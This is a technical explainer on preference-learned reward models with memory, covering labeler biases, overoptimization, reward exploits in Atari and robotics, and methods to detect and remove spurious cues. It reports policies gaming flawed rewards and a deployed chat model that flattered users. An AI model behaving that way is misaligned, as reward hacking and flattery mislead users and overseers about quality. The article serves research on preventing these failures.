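Suppose one clip has a quality of 5 in each of four seconds and another has 2, 2, 2 and 9. The first has the higher total, 20 against 15. But if a labeler scores each clip by averaging its highest and final quality, the second gets 9 and the first gets 5. A reward model with memory can learn this scoring rule, and a policy trained on that model may perform poorly for most of an episode and very well at the end.

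One view is that the labeler's judgment is the preference, and the model should reproduce it. Early and colleagues give the example of a holiday-planning assistant that learns from customers' ratings. If the aim is for people to remember their holidays fondly, it makes sense to spend more of the budget on the best day and the last day. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) also uses the peak-end rule to extract information from human feedback. When a person interrupts a robot, one version of the method assumes that the perceived quality of the robot's behaviour peaked and then fell until the interruption, and derives preferences from this pattern.

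The other view is that the effect is an error in the label. If a robot spills a drink at the start of a clip, the spill matters just as much even if the labeler has half forgotten it. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) treats the peak-end rule as a possible departure from an accurate sum over the steps. Its researchers showed each pair of clips side by side, hoping to partly reduce the effect.

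People can prefer a good ending for reasons other than memory. Knox and colleagues compared pairs of segments with the same difference in total reward and found that people's choices still depended on where the segments started and ended. A segment that ends one step from the goal has better prospects than one that ends far away, so preferring it can be reasonable.

Leaving history out of the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. A model without memory can't represent the peak-end rule, but it can give too much reward to states that often occur at the end of a clip. Early and colleagues therefore recommend including the labeler's biases in the reward model either way. They leave open whether an agent should then maximize the reward with or without those biases.

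Removing a bias requires knowing which part of the learned memory represents it, and the comparisons may not show this. A labeler who forgets early spills and one who remembers them but minds them less could give the same answers. Replaying the start of each clip before asking for a judgment would help distinguish them, because it should change the first labeler's answers but not the second's.

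## How do policies misbehave when they optimize such a reward model?

Early and colleagues found the memory error in their key task by hand-writing a path on which the agent waits at the treasure without the key. An agent trained with reinforcement learning can find such paths on its own, because it tries many behaviours and repeats those with a high learned reward.

### How a small error grows

Suppose the true return of a trajectory is x and the learned return is x + 0.05z, where z has no effect on the true reward. In the training data, x and z are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 respectively, and z has mean 0.

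1. In comparisons, the error hardly matters. Between two trajectories, x differs by about 2.8 (one standard deviation) and 0.05z by only 0.07. The model therefore orders 99.2% of pairs correctly, and held-out pairs from the same source give the same result.
2. Policy training brings in the cost of raising each feature. Suppose the agent has 10 units of effort per episode, and each unit adds either 1 to x or 100 to z. A unit spent on z earns 5 in learned reward, compared with 1 for a unit spent on the task.
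3. The policy moves all its effort to z. It ends with a learned return of 50 and a true return of 0, whereas doing the task would have given 10 under both.
4. By now z is 1,000, far beyond anything in the training data, and no comparison has tested whether the score should keep rising that far.

The spinning arm in Reacher is a real example of this process. The damage depends on how far the learned reward keeps rising with z. If the reward for z levelled off at z = 50, the policy would put half a unit of effort into z and the rest into the task, and its true return would be 9.5.

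### Why a low test error is no guarantee

Suppose 0.1% of the recorded trajectories are of one bad kind, and a reward model scores this kind above all others but orders the rest correctly. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a trajectory, so the model gets at least 99.8% of test pairs right. A policy that maximizes this model's reward will always produce the bad kind if it can. Its regret, the true return it loses compared with the best policy, is the gap in true return between the best trajectory and the bad one.

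Better coverage limits the regret. Assume that the agent can choose any trajectory, that each has a probability of at least q in the data, and that the learned return is wrong by ε on average. Let a be the trajectory with the highest learned return and b the one with the highest true return. Since the model scores a at least as high as b, the true gap between them can't exceed the two errors added together. These two errors contribute at least q times their sum to the average, so

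regret ≤ ε / q.

Longer histories weaken this limit. With two possible observations and 20 steps, there are over a million histories, so q is below one in a million, and the formula guarantees a regret below 1 only if the average error is below a millionth. If the true and learned rewards both depend only on the current observation, the same argument applies to each step separately, and the data need to cover only the two observations.

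This is a worst-case limit, so it doesn't show how often training produces such errors. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a related result by Zhu and colleagues for linear rewards and Bradley-Terry labels. The best-fitting reward converges to the true one there, but a policy trained on it can still fail where a policy trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data meet a coverage condition.

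### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true performance changes as a language model is optimized more strongly for a learned reward. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons that the gold model had labelled without error.

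The researchers tried two ways of optimizing. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the learned reward selects one. The alternative was reinforcement learning. They measured the distance from the original policy as d = √KL, where KL is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. The gold reward, set to 0 for the original policy, followed these formulas:

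- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain and β the later loss. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak for best-of-n at d = α/(2β), and the gold reward returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at about 1,400 responses. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gold reward returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

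Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000. More comparisons and larger reward models both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimize more, although the researchers tested only two sizes.

Random error alone would not produce this curve. Suppose the learned score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 4 points above the mean then has an expected quality 2 points above the mean, and one that scores 10 points above has an expected quality 5 points above. Expected quality rises half as much as the score, so more optimization never lowers it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike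 the training data. They give the example of answer length, which might correlate with quality throughout the training data but not in much longer answers. They did not test which features caused the decline in their own experiments. Their results also do not account for any difference between the gold model and what people want.

A similar curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, and used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length, a known cue, changed the win rate at a given distance but did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse.

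Aouad and colleagues ask how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, which the 2022 formulas leave implicit. In their theoretical model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. If the policy's KL distance is at most K, no method can gain more than

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

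With σ = 1 and p = 0.001, 300,000 comparisons limit the gain to 3.58. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit to 3.77 and the useful KL by only about 0.7. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, growth of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. But the theoretical model has no shared features, so comparing two responses provides no information about a third. It can't represent a cue such as length, which raises the scores of many responses at once.

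The decline isn't universal. The learned rewards for HalfCheetah and the walking robots in *MAPL* stayed good enough for useful policies.

### When small rewards add up over time

Neither of two Atari results shows a policy that learned to exploit the length of a game, though both appear to.

In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training and labeled them using the game's own score. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

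The researchers say the reward model captured only part of the true reward, because the policy's behaviour changed during training while the comparisons did not. They don't attribute the endless rallies to a reward for duration. If the model learned the penalty for losing a point but no reward for winning one, an endless rally and a won point both earn 0, and the policy has no reason to end the rally. A constant reward per step is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had joined the games into one continuous episode, in which every policy collects that constant. The Pong result is therefore better evidence of a missing causal feature than of a spurious one.

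Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, deliberately tested whether a learned reward favors longer games. Their method samples many reward functions that fit 12 ranked recordings of a game and averages their predictions. In the shooting game Beam Rider, they noticed that better agents also survived longer, so the learned reward might include a small bonus for every step. To check, they wrote a policy that does nothing. They did the same for Breakout, where the idle policy never releases the ball.

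The table compares the idle policies with the best of four agents trained on the game's real score. The last row shows a policy trained on the learned reward.

| Game and policy | Predicted return | Game score | Steps | Predicted return per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, trained on real score | 57.6 | 2,587 | 2,965 | 19.4 |
| Beam Rider, idle | 102.5 | 0 | 99,994 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, trained on real score | 13.9 | 41 | 1,021 | 13.6 |
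| Breakout, idle | 41.2 | 0 | 7,000 | 5.9 |
| Breakout, trained on learned reward | 98.2 | 401 | 8,780 | 11.2 |

The idle policies had high predicted returns because they collected reward for much longer than the trained agents, though they earned less per step. Another test in Beam Rider, which held length equal, supports this. A person recorded four games of 1,000 steps each, including one where the player only pretended to fight and another where the player flew into enemy bullets. The predicted returns ranked all four correctly.

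However, no policy learned to do nothing. The Breakout policy trained on the learned reward scored 401, compared with 32 for the best recording. Optimization could have exploited the learned reward's error on idle policies, but in Breakout it produced a better policy. The original recordings contained no idling. After the researchers added one idle game, ranked below the others, and one game by the trained policy, ranked above them, the idle policy's predicted return in Breakout fell to −5.0.

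### Repeated events, flags and memory states

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports a clearer case of a policy exploiting an event. Contractors compared clips of about 1.7 seconds from Pong and Breakout, and prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. Dropping the ball was then sometimes worthwhile for the agent, because the restart offered an easy hit. Whether the hit is a spurious cue depends on the standard. It is a poor guide to the game's score, but the contractors may really have preferred hits, or a hit may have been the only sign of good play they could see in such a short clip.

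The researchers also took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents' return under the learned reward rose while their game score collapsed. The researchers suggest that the models' poor timing of rewards made this possible. A comparison gives one label to 25 steps, so a model may place the reward for picking up an object on the steps just before the pickup. An agent could then collect that reward repeatedly by approaching the object, backing away and approaching again.

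These reward models received only the last four frames, so they couldn't recognize that the agent had just collected the same reward. A longer history would allow a reward model to detect repetition, but it could also create new targets for the policy. Three failures seem likely:

- The policy repeats a rewarded event. If the model gives 1 point each time a count of lifted boxes goes up, a robot can lift one box, put it down and lift it again.
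- The policy triggers a flag without doing the task. Suppose a flag for "drawer opened" switches on when the drawer moves by a centimetre. In recordings where everyone who starts to open a drawer finishes, the flag predicts success. A policy can earn the same reward by nudging the drawer.
- The policy holds on to a memory state. Suppose a model gives 0.2 for every step after the agent has fetched the key, and 10 for reaching the treasure, which ends the episode. An agent with the key at step 10 and the treasure at step 30 earns 14. One that fetches the key at step 10 and then stands still until step 100 earns 18.

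The dropped ball is an observed case of repetition, although the reward model had no event count. The drawer example is a prediction. The closest evidence for holding a memory state is the still-water benchmark, where some reward models apparently learned the spurious goal.

### Approval and style in deployed chat models

Developers of chat models have described similar problems in released products. This evidence is less controlled than the experiments, and the developers may combine many reward signals, not all of them learned from comparisons.

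In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

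An extra reward signal can lead a policy to learn behavior that the main signal penalizes. Suppose the main signal takes 1 point from a flattering answer and user ratings add 2. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, flattery increases the total reward when 2w exceeds 1 − w, which happens when w is above one third. A small change in the weights near that point can reverse what the policy learns.

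OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery, and its standard tests did not reveal the problem. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the rating signal.

The update also changed how the model used memory, the information that ChatGPT keeps about a user. OpenAI reports that memory made flattery worse in some cases, but says it has no evidence of a broad increase. This is weak evidence about history in reward models, because OpenAI describes memory as a feature of the chatbot and doesn't say whether any reward model received it.

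The second account, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), traces a stylistic habit to a particular reward. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Later analysis found that responses in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions. The word was thus about 78 times as common per response there as elsewhere.

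OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. The goal was playful language, and mentioning creatures had apparently become an easy way to score well. This comparison controls for the task, but the outputs could still differ in other ways, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the creature words.

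The reward applied only to responses with the Nerdy personality, but the habit also spread to responses without it. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions during training. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which some rewarded responses containing the words became examples for later training, and the next model used the words more readily. GPT-5.5 showed a further increase even though OpenAI never released it with that personality. Removing a faulty reward may therefore not remove the habit if data the reward helped produce remain in use.

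### Failures that the reward model didn't cause

A policy can misbehave even when the reward model is right. Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes of bad behavior: the reward model fits the labels badly, the agent fails to maximize the learned reward, the labels contain mistakes, or the labeler wants something other than what the game's score measures.

Comparing learned and true returns during training helps to distinguish a faulty reward model from poor exploration or training. In the three games where agents exploited a frozen reward model, the learned return rose as the game score fell, so the agents were successfully maximizing the learned reward. If both returns stay low, exploration or training is more likely the problem. Tien and colleagues did a similar check by scoring a good reference policy with the learned reward.

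The racing game Enduro illustrates a failure of exploration. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on comparisons based on the game's score. The agents scored 0, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of passing other cars through random actions. Ibarz and colleagues used the same kind of labels with a different learning algorithm, and their agents scored 1,600. But they also used more labels, 6,800 instead of 5,500, so the algorithm may not account for the whole difference.

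In Montezuma's Revenge, human labels led to a passive agent because the labelers penalized deaths, which the game's score does not. Mistakes in the labels, which the researchers observed at rates of 5% to 10%, also did significant harm in this game. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agents never learned to surface for air. The researchers had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, and the agents gained more from the extra time shooting enemies than they lost to the penalty. A reward model that reproduced that trade-off perfectly would have led to the same behaviour.

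## How can spurious history cues be detected and removed?

A tester can look for a misleading history feature by editing a trajectory's past and checking whether the reward model's score changes. Comparing learned and true returns can reveal that the model is at fault, but not which feature misled it. The tests below adapt methods that researchers have used separately on policies, texts and hand-written paths. No published study appears to have run all of them on a preference-trained reward model with memory.

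### Four tests of how a model uses history

| Test | Expected result for a causal feature | Warning sign of a spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ending and swap the earlier part | The score changes when the swap changes a relevant event | The score changes when only irrelevant details differ |
| Shift the clock | The score changes only where the task has a rule about time | The score changes in a task without such a rule |
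| Insert or delete an event | The score changes by the event's true value | The score changes after an irrelevant event, perhaps more with each repetition |
| Train a policy on the model and judge its behaviour | The learned return and people's judgements rise together | The learned return rises while people's judgements get worse |

A changed score may be correct, so people have to judge the same edited trajectories unless the tester has the true reward. The model relies on a spurious feature if its score changes when their judgement doesn't, and it has missed a causal feature if their judgement changes but the score stays the same.

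In the key task, agents that have fetched the key tend to reach the treasure late. A tester can record ten steps at the treasure and join them to four beginnings. Starting the agent beside the key gives an early arrival with the key, and letting the agent wander gives a late arrival without the key. The tester then adds up the learned rewards for only the last ten steps, because the beginnings may also earn reward. The scores in this table are invented.

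| | Arrives at step 15 | Arrives at step 40 |
|---|---|---|
| With the key | 5 | 10 |
| Without the key | 1 | 6 |

The true reward is 10 in both cells of the top row and 0 in both cells of the bottom row, so having the key should add 10 and arriving late should add nothing. In the model's rewards, the key adds only 4 and arriving late adds 5. Ordinary held-out comparisons would hardly reveal this, because most of them pair a late arrival with the key and an early arrival without it. The model ranks those pairs correctly, giving the first a reward of 10 and the second a reward of 1. It makes a mistake only when an early arrival with the key is compared to a late arrival without it.

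Replacing the beginning of a trajectory can create an impossible history. If the new beginning leaves the agent on the left of the square and the ending starts on the right, the agent jumps across in a single step. The score may then change because the input is strange rather than because the key status or the time changed. Joining trajectories only where their states match helps, as does restoring a simulator to the end of the new beginning and continuing from there. A control swap, whose new beginning has the same key status and arrival time as the old one, helps show how much the join itself affects the score. If the control changes the score by 0.5 and the real swap changes it by 5, the join explains little of the effect.

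Even when the visible states match, swapping in a different beginning can change the present as well as the past, for example if a robot cracked a cup earlier and the crack doesn't show. Other swaps create combinations that can never occur, such as arriving with the key sooner than any route allows. Errors on those do less harm because no policy can produce them. But a policy may still be able to produce a combination that is missing from the recordings.

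To shift the clock, the tester adds a constant, such as 40, to every step number in the input and changes nothing else. One useful test applies the same shift to both segments of a pair that start at the same step and have the same length. If the clock is a separate term in the reward, the predicted preference stays the same. If the preference changes, the model has combined the clock with the state, which can do harm even in episodes of fixed length. A model with memory may count steps internally, so there would be no number to edit. Adding idle steps at the beginning shifts its count but also changes the history.

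Inserting an event also lengthens the trajectory, so the comparison trajectory should be equally long. If the tester makes the agent touch a wall and return, which takes six steps, the comparison should have six idle steps in the same place. Repeating the insertion two, five and ten times shows whether the score keeps rising. If it does, a policy could keep gaining reward by touching the wall forever. When deleting an event, the tester has to make sure that the steps before and after it still fit together.

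All these edits require a guess about which cue to test. Training a policy on the reward model doesn't, because optimization searches for anything that raises the score. The trajectories it produces are also ones that can actually occur. The reward model predicts how often people will prefer the new policy's behaviour to the recordings, and fresh labels can test that prediction. If it predicts 95% and people prefer the new behaviour in only 40 of 100 pairs (again invented numbers), the model is wrong about the behaviour it encourages. This test requires a training run as well as the labels, and even if one policy behaves well, the next run may still exploit a flaw. Once a policy does fail, edits to its own trajectories can help to find the cause.

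A tester can also look inside the model, as Tien and colleagues did with gradient saliency. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity using only a few active features at a time. In text reward models, a pattern in these features separated unstable preferences from stable ones, and the researchers could intervene on it without retraining the model. They suggest monitoring the features during policy training as a next step. It is not yet known whether a clock or an event count would show up as clearly.

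### Asking people for their reasons

A person who prefers one trajectory can usually say why, and the reason may distinguish two features that the comparison alone cannot. Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, uses these reasons. A frozen language model turns the task description into a list of numbers θ and the stated reason into another list ψ. A trainable network turns each trajectory into a list φ of the same length, and the reward is the dot product φ·θ.

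The method splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²)·ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. Training minimizes the sum of three losses, the last two with adjustable weights:

- The reason loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to r∥ alone, so the part along the reason has to explain the preference.
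- The consistency loss stops the remainder from explaining it. One version, EC, penalizes (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))², so the remainders should be equal. A milder version, IC, only encourages the difference in r∥ to exceed the difference in r⊥, and adds the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the whole reward.
- The ratio loss is positive when r∥ makes up more than a chosen fraction of the total size, |r∥| + |r⊥|. It keeps the reward from collapsing into the part along the reason.

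As an example with invented numbers, let ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (1, 1). Lifting the large red box has φ = (2, 2), and lifting the small blue box has φ = (0, 0). The total rewards are 4 and 0, and each coordinate contributes half of the difference. The EC penalty is the squared difference between the second coordinates, (2 − 0)² = 4, and training can remove it by making those coordinates equal. The first coordinate then has to account for the preference.

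These losses do not force the first coordinate to represent size. If the network trained on a single task in which the large box was always red, it could satisfy them by encoding colour there instead. However, all the reported tests train on at least two tasks, and the colours differ between them. The larger cube is red when the robot has to pick it up and blue when it has to place it in a bin, but the reason is "the cube is larger" in both tasks. Size fits that reason each time, whereas red would have to mean "larger" in one task and blue in the other. The variety of tasks is therefore probably part of why the method works.

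In the main tests, programs generated 1,000 comparisons per task, or 500 when the input was camera images. The researchers then swapped the colours and checked how often the reward model still preferred the correct trajectory. A separate image test used background colour as the misleading cue. The table averages the reported accuracies over tasks. "Reason as extra score" is a simpler method that also receives the reasons but doesn't split the reward.

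| Test with the cue reversed | Standard, one task at a time | Standard, several tasks | Reason as extra score | ReCouPLe-EC | ReCouPLe-IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube colour, numerical input, two tasks | 68.5% | 71.0% | 71.0% | 88.0% | 72.0% |
| Cube colour, numerical input, four tasks | 80.6% | 86.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% | 81.9% |
| Cube colour, images, two tasks | 38.9% | 42.0% | 55.2% | 84.7% | 68.0% |
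| Cube colour, images, four tasks | 32.3% | 70.5% | 88.9% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Background colour, images, two tasks | 17.3% | 29.7% | not reported | 73.7% | 84.7% |

Accuracies far below 50% mean that the model was following the colour. On the task of pulling the larger cube, the standard image model made no errors before the swap but was right only 5.3% of the time after it. Reasons helped most in these image tests.

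With numerical input, training on a wider variety of tasks provided much of the same benefit as ReCouPLe-EC. On picking and placing, ReCouPLe-EC outperformed standard multi-task training by an average of 17 points when those were the only two training tasks, but by about 5 points when the training data also included pushing and pulling. Removing the consistency loss lowered average accuracy under swapped colours from 87.2% to 72.6% with two tasks and from 87.8% to 74.5% with four.

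Hwang and colleagues also varied the amount of data in the two-task setting. As the number of comparisons per task increased from 200 to 2,000, the standard multi-task model's accuracy on picking with swapped colours rose from 57.3% to 69.3%, and ReCouPLe-EC's rose from 73.3% to 91.3%. They conclude that ordinary training soon reaches a ceiling because more samples reinforce the spurious cue. Results for the simpler method with reasons weaken that claim somewhat, since its accuracy on the same task rose from 54.0% to 76.0%, mostly between 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons. But on placing, neither of the simpler methods improved after 1,000 comparisons.

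People would not have to explain every choice. ReCouPLe-EC reached 78.3% on picking and 94.0% on placing with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, compared with 82.0% and 94.0% when every comparison had a reason. Policies trained offline, from existing recordings, also had higher success rates with the learned rewards than with the simpler methods, and performed up to twice as well on a new task.

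Hwang and colleagues assume that the reasons are reliable and did not test wrong ones. Judging by the losses, a consistently false reason could be worse than none. If someone preferred the large box but consistently said "because it is red", the reason loss would make colour explain the preference, and the EC loss would push differences in size out of the remainder. An ordinary model could at least divide the weight between colour and size. Occasional mistakes, by contrast, would compete with correct reasons elsewhere in the data. Incomplete reasons are also a risk. If a person cares about size and smoothness but mentions only size, EC discourages the model from learning about smoothness, while IC leaves it more room to do so.

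The closest test used 16 paraphrases of the reason per task, some of which also named the colour, such as "red cube is larger". Accuracy on picking rose from 82.0% to 86.7%. Every paraphrase still mentioned the right feature, so this is evidence of tolerance for different wording but doesn't show what happens when the reason is wrong.

ReCouPLe adds up separate representations of each state and action, so its reward can't depend on earlier events unless the state records them. If the network had memory, a reason such as "because it fetched the key first" could in principle separate fetching the key from the arrival time. The swapped-colour test would then use early arrivals with the key and late arrivals without it.

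### Changing the training data for text models

Another approach adds training examples that break the link between the cue and the label. For each prompt, *RRM* creates new response pairs using responses written for other prompts. A response written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt, and two responses written for other prompts tie. A long or heavily formatted response is then about as likely to lose as to win in the new pairs, so nobody has to list the misleading features in advance.

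The procedure creates 14 new examples from each original one. To save computation, the researchers kept only the new examples where an ordinary reward model's prediction was off by at least 0.2, which expanded the dataset from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on the benchmark's difficult chat questions rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

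The effect on selected responses was larger. When each reward model chose the best of 64 responses, the average length fell from 2,992 characters with the ordinary model to 1,770 with the new one. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. The researchers also planted a cue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred training responses. The new model chose responses with that phrase less often than the ordinary one did.

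The researchers claim to prove that the added examples remove any effect of context-free features on the label. This claim seems too strong for a flexible network. The data still includes the original comparisons, in which longer responses win more often. A network could learn to check whether each response fits the prompt and use length when both do.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses response quality more directly. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then to rewrite a response to be better or worse in one of them. The better version is labeled as preferred. To teach the reward model what to ignore, Crome also pairs two responses with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. For example, if making a response clearer also made it longer, the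 two versions are labeled a tie under the unrelated question, where the extra length should not raise the reward.

If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), the loss for a tie is

−½·[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The loss on a pair labelled as a tie is smallest when the reward difference Δ is 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.55 at Δ = 3. A tie therefore pushes the weight on an irrelevant feature towards zero, without the risk of overcorrection that comes with Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual training.

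The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built on the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 with the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Training method | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| Swapped contexts, as in *RRM* | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Crome did worse than swapped contexts on difficult chat but much better on safety. A version that compares both responses directly instead of scoring each one separately did even better, averaging 87.8%. When each method chose the best of 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45.5% of the time and RRM's 22.0%, and the rest were ties.

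Robustness improved less than one might expect from these gains. On reWordBench, which alters the inputs without changing their meaning, the direct-comparison version did better than its rivals on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with 21.5% lower for the *RRM* method, so most of the sensitivity to irrelevant changes remained.

Crome also depends on the language model that writes its examples. If that model lists thoroughness as a quality and adds text to demonstrate it, the improved responses will train the reward model to score longer responses higher, and the ties may not fully undo this. Srivastava and colleagues prove that Crome can recover the causal features, but only in an idealized setting where rewrites are perfect and causal features don't influence spurious ones. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with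 Guarantees* (2025) notes that such data-centred methods typically lack rigorous guarantees.

Some researchers use optimization to find the examples. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) adds adversarial responses to the training data and reports reward models that are harder to exploit and lead to better policies. This is similar in principle to collecting new comparisons on the current policy's behaviour, which did not fix the reward in Tien and colleagues' test.

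History cues could be handled in the same way, by training on trajectories with swapped beginnings. Two trajectories with the same ending and key status but different arrival times would be labeled a tie. This needs no new human labels, but someone has to know that arrival time is irrelevant. In a timed task, where arrival time matters, the same examples would teach the model to ignore a causal feature.

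### Ensembles and the errors they share

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how well this works for text. At each of three sizes, they trained five language models from scratch that differed only in random seed, then adapted each one five times to make 25 reward models per task and size.

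All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point on summaries and helpful dialogue. But when two models from different initial training runs each picked the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time. The disagreement grew as policies moved away from the training data.

Each Bradley-Terry model can add its own constant to all scores for a prompt, so a median across models would be meaningless without a correction. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps the scores centred near zero. They tried combining scores using the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the reward when models disagree. Ensembles of five did better than single models, and ensembles whose members came from different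 pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

Policies still exploited errors that all the ensemble members shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and dialogue models overused formulaic formats. All the members gave a high score to one wordy reply that did not answer the question.

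Averaging an ensemble can't remove errors that its members share. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, each with variance 1. A single model's error then has variance 2. Averaging five models reduces the variance of the independent part to 0.2 and the total to 1.2, but adding more members can't bring the total below 1. Subtracting the standard deviation doesn't help with the shared part, because a shared error shifts every member's score equally and causes no disagreement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that judges trained on related data can share the errors that optimization finds. It also cites a 2022 result by Gleave and Irving, in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random for language reward models.

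Members of an ensemble may disagree about some spurious history cues and all learn others. In the still-water tasks, the learned goal seemed to depend on the random seed, so members could disagree about calm water. But if every recorded agent with the key arrives late, all the members may learn to reward lateness. In that case, it might help to give one member the key flag without the clock and another member both, then have a person judge the trajectories on which they strongly disagree. No one has yet tried this on preference-trained reward models.

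### Keeping only what stays stable

Shared data need not lead to a shared error if the data come from situations where the cue behaves differently. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM, 2019) uses the example of recognizing cows in photographs. Cows usually stand on green backgrounds, but how often they do varies with the source of the photographs, while a cow's appearance stays the same. IRM therefore keeps the training data in separate groups, called environments, and favours features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

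In its practical form, IRM minimizes

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ·‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here R_e is the error in environment e, Φ is the learned predictor, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient measures whether scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the error in environment e. It is zero in every environment only if the same scale suits them all.

Suppose late arrival agrees with people's preference in 90% of comparisons from one group of starting positions and 70% from another. In a Bradley-Terry model with only this cue, the best weight is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 in the first group and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.8 in the second, so no single weight is best for both. If having the key agrees with the preference in 95% of comparisons in both groups, the best weight for that cue is 2.9 in each, and the penalty doesn't discourage using it.

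If late arrival had agreed 90% of the time in both groups, the penalty would have allowed it too. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which tests IRM on text classification, states that the spurious correlation has to vary across the training environments while the relevant relation stays the same, and the researchers built their training sets to meet this condition. Even then, IRM may not succeed. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple setting in which IRM chooses an invariant predictor that generalizes worse than another one.

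*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) applies the idea to rewards, but learns them from experts' demonstrations instead of comparisons. Its environments can differ in how the world responds to actions, where the demonstrations start, or what the experts prefer. Differences in taste would make this harder with human comparisons. If half the labelers want speed and half want care, the relation between speed and preference varies between the two groups, and an invariance penalty may discard a feature that matters to both.

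### Less history or more varied history?

The simplest way to remove a spurious history cue is to leave it out of the reward model's input. A model that never receives a step count can't infer elapsed time from it. This requires no extra labels or new training method, and designers can keep the few facts that matter, such as a key flag or keyframes. But the remaining input can still carry information about the past, for example through calm water or the robot's pose or position.

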